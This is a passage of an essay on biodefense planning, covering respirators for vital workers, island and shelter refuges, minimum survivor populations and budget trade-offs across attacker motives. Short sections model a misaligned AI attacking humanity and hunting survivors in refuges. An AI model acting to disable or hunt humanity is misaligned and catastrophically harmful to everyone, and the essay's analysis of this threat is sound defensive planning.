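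Against a disabling attack, the first 27 million masks provide most of the benefit, but a worker who has a mask may still stay home to care for a sick child. If vital workers live in households of about 2.5 people, covering their families would take up to 40 million more masks, or $400 million at $10 each. Society would also depend on biomedical researchers to find a cure, and protecting them would cost even less. The United States has fewer than 200,000 of them, so even $200 masks for all of them would cost less than $40 million.

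The remaining 270 million or so masks would save many lives but add less to society's ability to function than the masks for vital workers. They would still provide some insurance in case the list of vital workers was wrong. After a few weeks, a country might discover it also needed people who repair pumps or make chemicals. An emergency that lasted for years would also require new workers to replace those who died, retired or burned out. If masks had kept the rest of the population healthy, the country would have people to train.

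## Refuges for a surviving minority

Refuges are for catastrophes in which other protections have failed. The occupants must avoid infection, support themselves until it is safe to leave, and then rebuild. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities a successful refuge needs. These two are hard to combine, because a refuge that nobody visits gets no deliveries of medicine or spare parts.

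A paper on space settlements, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), gives a simple way to value a refuge that is already running:

reduction in extinction risk = chance that everyone else dies × chance that the refuge survives if they do

It is easy to overestimate a refuge's chance of surviving a pandemic that kills everyone outside. A bunker might get through 99% of all pandemics but only 30% of those that severe, and only the 30% matters for preventing extinction. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 2%, the bunker would lower the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points. A settlement that needs imported medicine or fuel could do much worse, since nobody would be left to send them.

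### How many survivors recovery needs

Estimates of the smallest group that could survive range from 22 people to several thousand, partly because researchers define survival differently. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes the simulation behind the lowest estimate, in which a Mars colony that started with 22 people stayed at ten or more for 28 years, apart from short dips. Because 28 years is only about one generation, the simulation gives little evidence about whether so few people could restart a civilization.

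Two other researchers, Marin and Beluffi, simulated groups over many generations and found that a group could reasonably survive if it started with more than 98 people. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked instead whether a small group could get all its work done. After allowing for sleep, meals and people too young or old to work, Salotti estimated that settlers would have an average of 7.5 hours a day each for work. One person could not grow food, make tools and maintain buildings in that time, but a group can share the work. If a task would take a lone settler r hours a year, each member of a group of n people spends

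r ÷ n^α

hours on it, where α is higher for tasks that are easier to share. If α is 0.5, a water system that would take one person 1,000 hours a year takes each member of a group of 100 only 100 hours. Adding up all the necessary tasks, Salotti found that a Mars settlement would need at least 110 people, who would spend about half their working time on child care, health care and other social tasks. Survivors on Earth would usually have air to breathe and soil to farm, but they might be much less organized than Salotti's settlers.

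Biologists who work on endangered species often recommend larger numbers. A common rule is an "effective" population of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. The effective population is usually much smaller than the actual one, because some individuals leave few or no offspring. According to *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, the long-term rule implies an actual population of 2,500 to 5,000. The paper also cites a study of 102 vertebrate populations in which the median requirement was 5,816 adults.

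People may be able to manage with fewer. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quotes a claim that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. This evidence is biased, though, because groups that died out left no descendants to study. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulated Neanderthal populations with 50 to 5,000 initial members and found that inbreeding was a risk mainly for those that started with 50. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, question whether the usual replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman is enough for a small population, because bad luck in a few families can make a large difference.

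A few hundred people therefore seems a reasonable minimum, and several thousand would be safer. A larger group would also recover faster. Growing 1% every year, which is very fast for a society without modern medicine, 100 people would take about 1,800 years to become 8 billion, while 5 million people would take about 740.

The 5 million could also keep some schools, hospitals and factories going. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks 100 survivors could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Hanson suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools.

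### Islands

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 independent island states with more than 250,000 people each and ranked Australia first, closely followed by New Zealand. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) combined 14 global indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. According to the research news service Newswise, Japan and Cuba came next, and the factors included education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change.

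An island can get a high combined score despite a fatal weakness. If all 14 indices had equal weight, an island that scored 0.9 on 13 of them and zero on food supply would average 0.84 and rank above Australia, even though its people would starve.

Covid-19 partly tested the ranking. The virus took longer to reach islands that had fewer visitors and were farther from other land. Islands also had about a third as many excess deaths per person as other places, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could best withstand global catastrophes. But some highly ranked islands did badly. Trinidad and Tobago was in the top ten, yet by January 2022 its reported death rate was nearly as high as that of the United States.

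Jehn and colleagues also looked at nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and the loss of infrastructure. Australia again did best, but they found no country resilient to everything. Even Australia and New Zealand would probably struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertilizer. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need but could not sustain an industrial society without trade.

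The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Jehn and colleagues relied partly on how often earlier papers named each country as resilient, and they acknowledge that a small group of researchers focused on Australia and New Zealand wrote many of those papers. Boyd, who helped create the island ranking, also co-wrote the review. Uruguay has many of the same advantages, but few people have studied it as a refuge.

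An island also has to close its border in time. *Small islands and pandemic influenza* found that relatively few island nations could keep out pandemic flu just by cutting travel, and that most would also need measures such as screening and quarantine. Boyd and Wilson left open how quickly each country could close its border, whether Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island might make a better refuge than a whole country, and how the people of a chosen island would feel about the role. According to Global & Disaster Medicine, they suggest that New Zealand rehearse closing its border in the meantime, because a rehearsal is cheap and would be useful in much milder pandemics.

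### Regions that close their borders

*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) distinguishes closed refuges, which have no contact with the outside, from open ones, which keep trading and stamp out any infections that get in. It studies two open refuges during Covid-19, China and Western Australia, neither of which is an island.

| Place | Population (millions) | Reported Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people by January 18, 2022 |
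|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| China | 1,471 | 0.4 |
| New Zealand | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Australia as a whole | 25.5 | 10.6 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1.4 | 228 |
| United States | 331 | 255 |

Western Australia's death rate amounts to about nine deaths, compared with nearly 700 if it had matched the rate of Victoria, the worst-hit Australian state. It closed its border to other states as well as foreign countries, and could afford to because mining, mostly of iron ore for export, made up 47% of its economy. It was the only state whose economy grew in 2019–2020. It reopened in March 2022, when most of its people had been vaccinated.

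China had much less natural protection. The pandemic started there, and the country shares more than 22,000 kilometers of land border with 14 neighbors. After two people who had crossed from Myanmar brought the virus back in, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents. Outside observers suspect that China undercounted its deaths, but Baum and Adams think the toll was still low. By April 2022 Omicron was spreading despite the controls, and a strict lockdown in Shanghai caused food shortages. Baum and Adams concluded that open refuges might not work against diseases as contagious as Omicron.

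A deadlier disease would give people more reason to obey the rules, but it could also kill the staff who enforce them. Western Australia was able to stay closed for almost two years because foreigners kept buying its iron ore and its people could get vaccines developed elsewhere. If most people elsewhere were dying, the state might lose its customers and have no vaccine.

China developed its own vaccines, and Baum and Adams think it could keep civilization going by itself. But its borders would be much harder to seal.

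### Sealed shelters

If mirror bacteria blew in on the wind, closing a border would not keep them out, and people would need shelters with filtered air, perhaps for years. *Refuges*, a reading list on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a December 2024 proposal for shelters whose materials might cost as little as $10,000 per person.

The shelter is an inflatable plastic tent that stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse. A fan draws air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure inside high enough that any leaks flow outward, as in the sealed homes described earlier. The surrounding building protects the tent from the wind, which could otherwise overcome that pressure.

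The designer wants the filters to reduce the number of bacteria by a factor of 10¹⁴, or 14 "logs" (tenfold reductions). Four people would need up to 160 cubic meters of air a day, which rounds up generously to 100,000 a year. If each cubic meter contained 10 million mirror bacteria, about as many microbes as researchers have measured in the worst dust storms, some 10¹² would reach the filters in a year. To keep the chance of letting one through that year to 1%, the filters would have to stop all but one in 10¹⁴.

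The best evidence for such extreme filtration comes from tests at Los Alamos of filters for plants that handled plutonium. Filters in series achieved 12 logs of reduction on average and 10 at worst, which would not be enough at the assumed level of contamination.

| Filtration | Bacteria expected to get in each year | Chance that at least one gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 logs | 100 | almost 100% |
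| 12 logs | 1 | 63% |
| 14 logs | 0.01 | 1% |

The designer is fairly confident that more filters would reach 14 logs, but nobody seems to have tested a complete shelter at that level. That target is a million times stricter than the one for Patel and colleagues' sealed homes, and even the target for the homes may be much too strict.

The price comes from a parts list that totals $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 each, excluding labor. At $10,000 per person, shelters would cost $50 million for 5,000 people and $3.4 trillion for the whole US population, so the plan could cover only a small minority.

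Critics doubt that people could live in these tents for long:

- Stored food loses vitamins and its fats spoil, and growing food indoors would supply only part of a diet.
- Gaskets, batteries and fans wear out, and there might be no factories left to replace them.
- The best protective suits have a protection factor of about 50,000, far below the shelter's, so occupants could spend little time outside.
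- Occupants would need training before the crisis, because a mistake during maintenance could let bacteria in.

One critic thought surviving for a few months was probably achievable, but surviving for decades was close to impossible without industry. The designer, who has started a company to sell the shelters, would consider it a success if 70% of them worked, and compares them to lifeboats, which don't save everyone either. A 70% success rate may be enough for a short emergency. But if 100 shelters housed six people each, and 70% of the remaining shelters got through each year, about 420 people would be alive after one year and only about 100 after five. That is just below Salotti's minimum, and the survivors would be spread over about 17 shelters whose occupants couldn't safely meet.

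The designer expects the shelters to keep people alive while others find a way to live outside again. This seems to be the strongest argument for the shelters, but it depends on laboratories and factories outside continuing to work. Money for shelters might therefore do the most good if it protected the scientists looking for a solution.

### Whether new refuges would matter

Beckstead argues that a refuge would help only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover when nobody outside could. The last two conditions rule out most disasters. Some would leave enough people alive outside to rebuild, and others are so destructive that the refuge would fail too. Climate change and other lasting environmental damage would still be there when the occupants came out.

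The world also has many accidental refuges. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland had bunker space for its whole population, and one private company estimated that 10,000 people had access to its shelters. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live with little outside help. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery*, a review that draws on Beckstead's research, also found few risks for which more shelters would help.

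A meeting of about 25 people interested in shelters came to a similar view in August 2022. In *Biodefense Shelters*, the blogger vaniver, who attended, calls the weekend a "successful failure" because the group investigated an idea, found it had little value and mostly stopped spending money on it. When vaniver asked who would live in a shelter or move their family into one, nobody raised a hand. The group's main objection was that the first refuge is worth far more than the next, and the first already exists. Ships reach the Pitcairn Islands, in the South Pacific, only about once a year, so even if a disease spread unnoticed for six months, there would be roughly a 50% chance that no ship had arrived in that time.

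These are good arguments against building expensive bunkers for general disasters, but they are weaker when the threat is a biological attack meant to kill everyone, which Beckstead treats as a possible exception. Most of the accidental refuges hold only a few months' food. The Swiss bunkers had enough for four and a half months, and Beckstead says government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. People inside could outlast a disease that disappeared once it ran out of people to infect, but probably not one that persisted in soil or animals.

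Remote peoples can support themselves for much longer, but mirror bacteria could reach them too. If they survived, they might take thousands of years to build an industrial society, or never want to. Beckstead accepts that people in a well-stocked refuge might do better, though even people who knew modern science might not manage to build one. The occupants would have only a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills, but they might be the only organized group of survivors with both in one place.

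Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, argue that because islands are numerous and varied, at least one is more likely to work as a refuge in a given catastrophe. They suggest combining islands with underground bunkers and nuclear submarines. Islands are vulnerable to threats such as tsunamis and diseases carried by birds.

Making better use of inhabited places would be cheaper than building new refuges. Vaniver's favorite idea is an island farm where young people do their national service. A refuge has to be occupied before anyone knows it is needed, and a farm with a permanent crew would be. A 40-day quarantine would take up about 7% of a 19-month tour but would be longer than a one-month visit. The crew would also find out each year whether they could feed themselves. They would be young and inexperienced, so they would need good manuals and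 a few older specialists.

### Refuges and the attacker's goal

Small refuges do almost nothing against coercion. In the earlier example, shelters for 5,000 of 340 million Americans would lower the expected harm from 100 units to about 99.999, far above the government's threshold of 50. A bunker for government leaders might let them keep making decisions, but people without bunkers might press even harder for a deal.

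Refuges are also a poor defense against an attacker who wants as many deaths as possible. Suppose 1,000 people lived in shelters that cost $10 million in total, and there was a 1% chance of an attack that killed 10% of people outside. The shelters would cost $10 million per expected life saved, compared with about $310,000 for the $10 masks in the earlier example. A country that closed its border could save many more people, but it would be protecting its general population.

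The case for refuges therefore depends on the risk of extinction, and it is much stronger for people who put a high value on future generations. That risk is very uncertain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the results of a forecasting tournament to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The estimate was 0.2% based on forecasters with good records and 3.9% based on experts in the field. A refuge could therefore make the difference between survival and extinction in at most one engineered pandemic in 500 by the forecasters' estimate, or about one in 26 by the experts'.

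A refuge could thwart an attacker who wanted to kill everyone but could do nothing more after releasing a disease. Because the attacker could not pursue survivors, distance, quarantine and enough food might be sufficient to keep them alive.

A misaligned AI that needed to disable humanity for only a few years could ignore a few hundred people in sealed tents. A country with millions of healthy people, its own power supply and a working government would be a much greater obstacle.

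### An attacker that looks for survivors

Beckstead includes runaway AI among the disasters too destructive for refuges to help, because a powerful hostile force could probably kill any survivors easily. Vaniver also thinks refuges work better against diseases than against AI, since an AI can plan against people.

That is probably true of an AI with millions of robots. But a moderately capable AI that had gambled on an attack and kept only a small base running might not be able to search the whole world, and would have other urgent uses for its machines.

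**Number.** If the attacker had a 90% chance of finding any given refuge, and each search was independent, the chance that at least one of N refuges stayed hidden would be

1 − 0.9^N

If each refuge had an independent 10% chance of surviving the attackers' searches, the chance that at least one survived would be 10% with one refuge, 65% with ten and more than 99% with fifty. But the searches might not be independent. If there were a 20% chance that one leaked list revealed every location, even a thousand refuges could not raise the chance above 80%. The survivors of a single small refuge might also be too few for the population to recover, so each refuge would need a few hundred people or a safe way to join others later.

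Dispersing refuges across different countries and owners would make it less likely that one discovery exposed them all. Using different designs and suppliers would prevent a single faulty part from disabling every refuge. This would raise costs, because each group would have to develop its own plans and training.

A refuge's location would be hard to keep secret. If 200 builders, suppliers and relatives knew it, and each had a 1% chance of revealing it, it would stay secret only about 13% of the time. The public couldn't check whether a secret refuge worked, and rival governments might suspect that its owner was preparing to use biological weapons. The refuge also wouldn't deter an attacker who didn't know it existed. A government could reduce the last three problems by announcing how many refuges it had and letting independent inspectors visit while keeping the locations private, though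 each inspector would add to the risk of a leak.

A large island can't hide, so it would have to rely on its size, its armed forces and the attacker's limited reach, but it would also have engineers and soldiers who could fight back. Small hidden refuges might last longer against a stronger attacker, though their occupants could do little except wait. Waiting would work against an AI whose equipment was failing. If the AI could repair itself and keep searching, hiding would only delay the occupants' deaths unless somebody else could stop the AI.

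## Dividing a budget when the attacker's goal is unknown

Governments have to buy most defenses before they know who will attack or why. They can still compare defenses by estimating how much harm each one would prevent under each of the three goals, then adding up the estimates.

### Adding up losses across goals

For each goal,

expected loss = chance of a successful attack × harm

The value of a defense is the total loss it prevents across the three attacker goals. Masks reduce the harm from an attack, while stricter control of laboratory materials makes a successful attack less likely.

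The numbers in this example are invented. They cover one decade and measure harm in deaths.

| Goal | Chance per decade | Deaths in an attack | Expected deaths | Share that protecting vital workers prevents | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Mass casualties | 1% | 50 million | 500,000 | 30% | 150,000 |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 20% | 1.6 million |
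| Total | | | about 8.5 million | | about 1.75 million |

The 1.75 million is an average over all possible outcomes. With these chances, about 97% of decades would pass without an attack, and in those decades the protection would save nobody.

The extinction attack is the least likely of the three but accounts for more than 90% of the benefit. Coercion accounts for about 0.01%, partly because a concession can harm a country without killing anyone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, a concession that cost $1 trillion would count as another 120,000 deaths, and coercion would still be a tiny part of the total. To match the mass-casualty row, each successful act of coercion would have to do as much harm as 25 million deaths. Few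 concessions would do that much harm, although leaving a misaligned AI running might.

Percentages also work poorly for coercion, because what matters is whether the government gives in. A government worried about blackmail should therefore work out separately the point at which it would concede.

### When a refuge is worth more

Suppose that for the same price, the government could build a refuge that would save almost nobody alive today but would cut the chance of extinction by 40%, from 0.1% to 0.06%. Protecting workers cuts it by 20%, to 0.08%. If F is the number of future people who would never be born after an extinction, the two options save

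workers: 1.75 million + 0.0002 × F

refuge: 0.0004 × F

The refuge is the better choice only if 0.0002 × F is more than 1.75 million, so F must be above about 8.75 billion.

An attacker who pursued survivors might find the refuge. If that lowered the refuge's effectiveness from 40% to 20%, both options would save the same number of future people, and protecting workers would always save 1.75 million more of the people alive now.

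A government can also buy some of each. Once it has equipped its vital workers, a second round of spending on them might achieve only a tenth as much. The refuge would then be the better second purchase if F were above about 460 million. Planners should therefore redo the comparison after each purchase instead of giving the whole budget to whichever option ranks first. They also have to allow for overlap, because two measures that would each prevent half of the same deaths would together prevent about three-quarters of them.

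The chance of an extinction attack is the least certain number in the example. Changing it affects the two options differently:

| Chance of an extinction attack per decade | Expected deaths that protecting workers prevents | Future lives needed for the refuge to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.2 million | 8.1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1.75 million | 8.75 billion |
| 0.01% | 310,000 | 15.5 billion |
| 0.001% | 166,000 | 83 billion |

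The refuge is never the better choice with fewer than 8 billion future lives at stake, however likely extinction becomes, because protecting workers also saves people alive today from the same attack. If extinction is very unlikely, most of the benefit of protecting workers comes from mass-casualty attacks, where the refuge does nothing. Raising the chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 10% would also raise the threshold for choosing the refuge to 15.5 billion future lives.

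### Forecasts of the yearly risk

Real estimates of the extinction risk differ by even more than the middle rows of that table. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biosecurity expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100 at 1%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.01%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these are about 0.13% and 0.0013% per decade.

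The experts also expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000 deaths. Expecting fewer very large attacks is hard to reconcile with their estimate of extinction risk, which was a hundred times as high as the superforecasters'. They may have been thinking of accidents when they estimated extinction risk, or answered each question without checking it against the others.

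Forecasts for mass casualties are somewhat closer together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and a 1.5% chance by 2050. That implies a risk of about 0.6% per decade between 2030 and 2050.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* described a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about smaller epidemics. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test described earlier. Over ten years, those yearly risks would add up to about 3% and 14%.

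Most participants expected this after 2030, but it had happened by April 2025. The experts might not say 1.5% now, because they may have been imagining an AI that was also better at many other things. But models have improved a lot since then, so 0.3% probably understates their views.

The survey can be compared with the tournament using the earlier rule that attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Under that rule, about one in 22 epidemics that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 50 million. A yearly risk of 1.5% for the smaller epidemic would imply about 0.7% per decade for the larger one, close to the superforecasters' figure and the invented 1%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although both sets of forecasters were guessing about events that have never happened.

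GovAI estimated the risk from lone attackers only. It estimated that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make a virus and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add an estimated 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

The experts in the survey thought safeguards could remove most of such an increase. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Some versions of the question also assumed that the most capable models would be proprietary, so these safeguards would reduce the risk less if people could download equally capable ones.

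None of these forecasts separates attackers by goal. CGSR reported after its 2026 workshop that specialists have "a clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat". A government therefore has to make its own guess about motives, and should check whether a different guess would change its choices.

### Attackers who change their plans

Attackers can respond to a defense by giving up, choosing another target or weapon, or waiting.

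Suppose masks discourage someone who would otherwise have killed 1,000 people with a disease. If there is a 60% chance that this person kills 50 people with a chemical weapon instead, the masks still save an expected 970 lives. If there is a 60% chance that the person instead kills 1,000 people in an unprotected neighboring country, the masks save an expected 400 lives, though the government that bought them might still claim credit for 1,000.

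*Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) modeled this kind of displacement for terrorism in general. In its model, if the United States deterred attacks on itself without reducing the overall supply of terrorism, attacks would rise sharply in most other rich countries. The paper suggests placing barriers where terrorists can't avoid them by moving their plots, which requires countries to plan together.

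Rich countries also have a selfish reason to cooperate if the disease is contagious, because an epidemic displaced to a neighbor can still cross the border, so counting displacement abroad as a success is risky.

An attacker's goal limits which targets they can switch to. A coercer who wants a concession from one government has to keep threatening that government, but could switch to cyberattacks. A mass killer can choose any crowded place. An AI that wants to disable humanity gains little from attacking only the least protected countries if the others can still shut it down, so it would have more reason to look for another weapon.

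Delaying an attack helps if defenders use the extra time. If the police have a 10% chance each year of catching a would-be attacker, a five-year delay gives them a 41% chance of preventing the attack. Delay is less clearly useful against an AI that grows stronger in the meantime.

Ordinary risk analysis handles these responses poorly because it treats an attacker's intentions as unpredictable. Classical game theory has the opposite problem because it assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and chances of success. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* uses an intermediate method, in which the defender estimates what the attacker would choose while remaining uncertain about what the attacker wants and knows. A biodefense planner could do this by estimating how each kind of attacker would respond and weighting the results by how likely each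 kind is. The paper is a theoretical study of monitoring websites, so it doesn't show that the method would work for biological attacks.

The review *Game Theory in Defence Applications* describes work by the researcher Bier, who recommends hedging across several targets and defenses instead of putting all resources into preventing the worst outcome. This advice fits the example above, where more than 90% of the result comes from one very uncertain number, the chance of extinction.

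### Early attempts to calculate what biodefense is worth

Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), in *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, compared preparedness to insurance. They estimated that an attack on a major city's suburb would cost between $478 million and $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed, depending on the agent. Giving people preventive drugs quickly after the attack was the best way to reduce the loss. For example, if the costliest attack had a 1% chance of happening each year and a drug program would prevent half the loss, the program would be worth up to $131 million a year.

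Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the comparison to extinction in 2017. They calculated the cost of saving one year of life as

C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of a program, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the years of life lost in each event, and R is the share of the loss that the program prevents.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's program would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a century of protection would cost $250 billion. They assumed the program would also prevent 20% of attacks, but would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because someone trying to cause human extinction would probably try to defeat medical defenses.

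They estimated the extinction risk in three ways. The first used a 2008 conference survey, in which the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The second started from the yearly chance that research on dangerous viruses would cause a pandemic, between 0.016% and 0.8%, and assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would cause extinction. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks to attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people.

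| Threat | Expected events per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Incident (1–10 deaths) | 100 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event (100–1,000 deaths) | 10 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster (10,000–100,000 deaths) | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, from research on viruses | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 |
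| Extinction, from past wars and attacks | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 |

Preventing extinction looks at least 100 times more cost-effective than preventing smaller attacks, mainly because Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted the lives of future generations. They assumed that, without extinction, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years.

They repeated the calculation with future benefits and costs discounted by 1% to 5% a year. Based on the survey, saving a year of life then cost between $770 and $52,000, still below the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable in health care. The other two methods gave results from $110,000 to $16 million, which would make ordinary health care a better purchase.

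Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the estimates uncertain and the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". They expect future technology to make the risk higher than their historical methods suggest, and recommend more research before governments spend large sums based on such weak evidence.

The comparison also leaves out everything between 100,000 deaths and extinction, which is a bigger problem for dividing a budget. The invented mass-casualty attack, with a 1% chance per decade of killing 50 million people, falls in that gap. By the same formula, with 50 years of life lost per death, preventing it would cost about $5,000 per year of life saved. Preventing the invented extinction attack would cost about $6,250 if only people alive today counted. These figures are close enough that a small change in either probability would reverse their order. The 2017 results strongly support preparing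 for very large attacks instead of small ones, but they don't show that preventing extinction should come before preventing an attack that kills tens of millions.

### How institutions choose in practice

In August 2026 RAND published nine strategies against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, they aim to limit access to dangerous information, limit access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers.

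RAND matched the strategies to six kinds of attacker, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states with science almost as advanced as America's. The main trade-off, as summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), is that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but would mostly fail against a state program, which is easier to deter. Ideological groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

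This avoids having to estimate the probability of each attacker, and means at least one strategy should work against each kind. But an attacker's goal matters as well as its resources. Two groups with the same money and skills may respond very differently to the same defense if one wants a concession and the other wants as many deaths as possible.

RAND considered only events about ten times as large as Covid-19 or worse, and concentrated on preventing a release instead of limiting the harm afterward. If "ten times" refers to reported deaths, the report covers attacks that kill about 70 million people or more. That would exclude almost all coercion, and even the mass-casualty attack in the example. RAND's strategies therefore complement masks and refuges, but a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on either.

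The hardest strategies would take more than four years to put in place, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies should share warning signs, because a pattern might be visible only when they combined their information.

Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that restrictions should still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive biological data. Limiting access could slow research that saves lives, including research that would lead to a cure. Although this harm is hard to measure, it should be weighed against the deaths a restriction is expected to prevent.

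*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also argues that fast responses to natural outbreaks deter attackers by showing that an attack would have little effect. One example is the accelerated development of a vaccine for the Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Such spending has a clear advantage over a stockpile that may never be used, because it saves lives even if nobody was planning an attack. Like other forms of denial, it probably deters a coercer more than a mass killer.

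Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, gathered possible measures from many sources and prioritized them by feasibility and impact. Biodefense budgets should also account for feasibility. A measure that would prevent 100,000 deaths but has only a 20% chance of becoming law prevents 20,000 deaths in expectation, fewer than a measure that is certain to become law and would prevent 30,000.

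In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) criticizes the American government for treating pandemics and biological weapons as one problem. The 2022 national strategy covers both and spreads the work across fifteen agencies. Nabi accepts that this made sense when natural and deliberate threats had similar limits, but thinks AI has changed that. Disease surveillance designed for natural outbreaks doesn't cover suspicious purchases, and the strategy doesn't discuss how to identify an attacker. Nabi wants the government to clarify which agencies are responsible, screen DNA orders, evaluate powerful biological design tools before release, and give the evaluators more money.

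Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would do much less against extinction than against ordinary attacks. This partly supports Nabi, because it implies that general preparedness loses most of its value against the most determined attackers. But Nabi's complaint applies mainly to surveillance, drugs and investigation. Respirators work against both kinds of threat, so splitting the whole budget in two would waste money.

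The two aims also seem to compete less than Nabi implies. The article puts federal pandemic preparedness funding at about $20 billion in fiscal year 2024, and supports a recommendation of $8 million to $10 million a year for the government's AI safety evaluators, which is at most 0.05% of that amount. The government could pay for this without cutting anything important, so the obstacle is probably a lack of attention rather than a lack of money.

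*How COVID-19 is reshaping U.S. national security policy* raises a different worry about combining security with public health, suggesting that the pandemic's most overlooked problem may be disinformation and lower confidence in institutions, which adversaries could exploit. That confidence matters most when the attacker's goal is coercion, and death counts and medical stockpiles don't measure it.

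### People alive now and people not yet born

Whether to build a refuge depends mostly on how much future people count, so better forecasts would not settle it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's population assumption implies about 200 trillion future lives of 80 years each, which is more than 20,000 times the 8.75 billion needed to justify the refuge in the example. Someone who gave future people no weight would never choose the refuge, but someone who gave each of them even a thousandth of the weight of a person alive today would.

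The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Many people think the first war differs more from peace than from the second war. In Parfit's view, being born later doesn't make a person matter less, just as living far away doesn't.

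Others think people have duties mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but preventing later births deprives nobody of a life. The philosopher James Lenman doubts that it matters in itself whether humanity ends sooner or later, since it must end eventually. An official might add that living taxpayers, who could die in the next pandemic, have the strongest claim on a public budget.

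Huge numbers of future lives can also make the calculation nearly impossible to refute. Suppose the $250 billion health program reduced the extinction risk by one part in a million instead of 1%. Nobody could tell a reduction that small from no reduction. Yet based on the 2008 survey, and with future people counted fully, the program would still cost only $1,250 to $50,000 per year of life saved and pass the usual test. Some philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical, because a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh any certain good.

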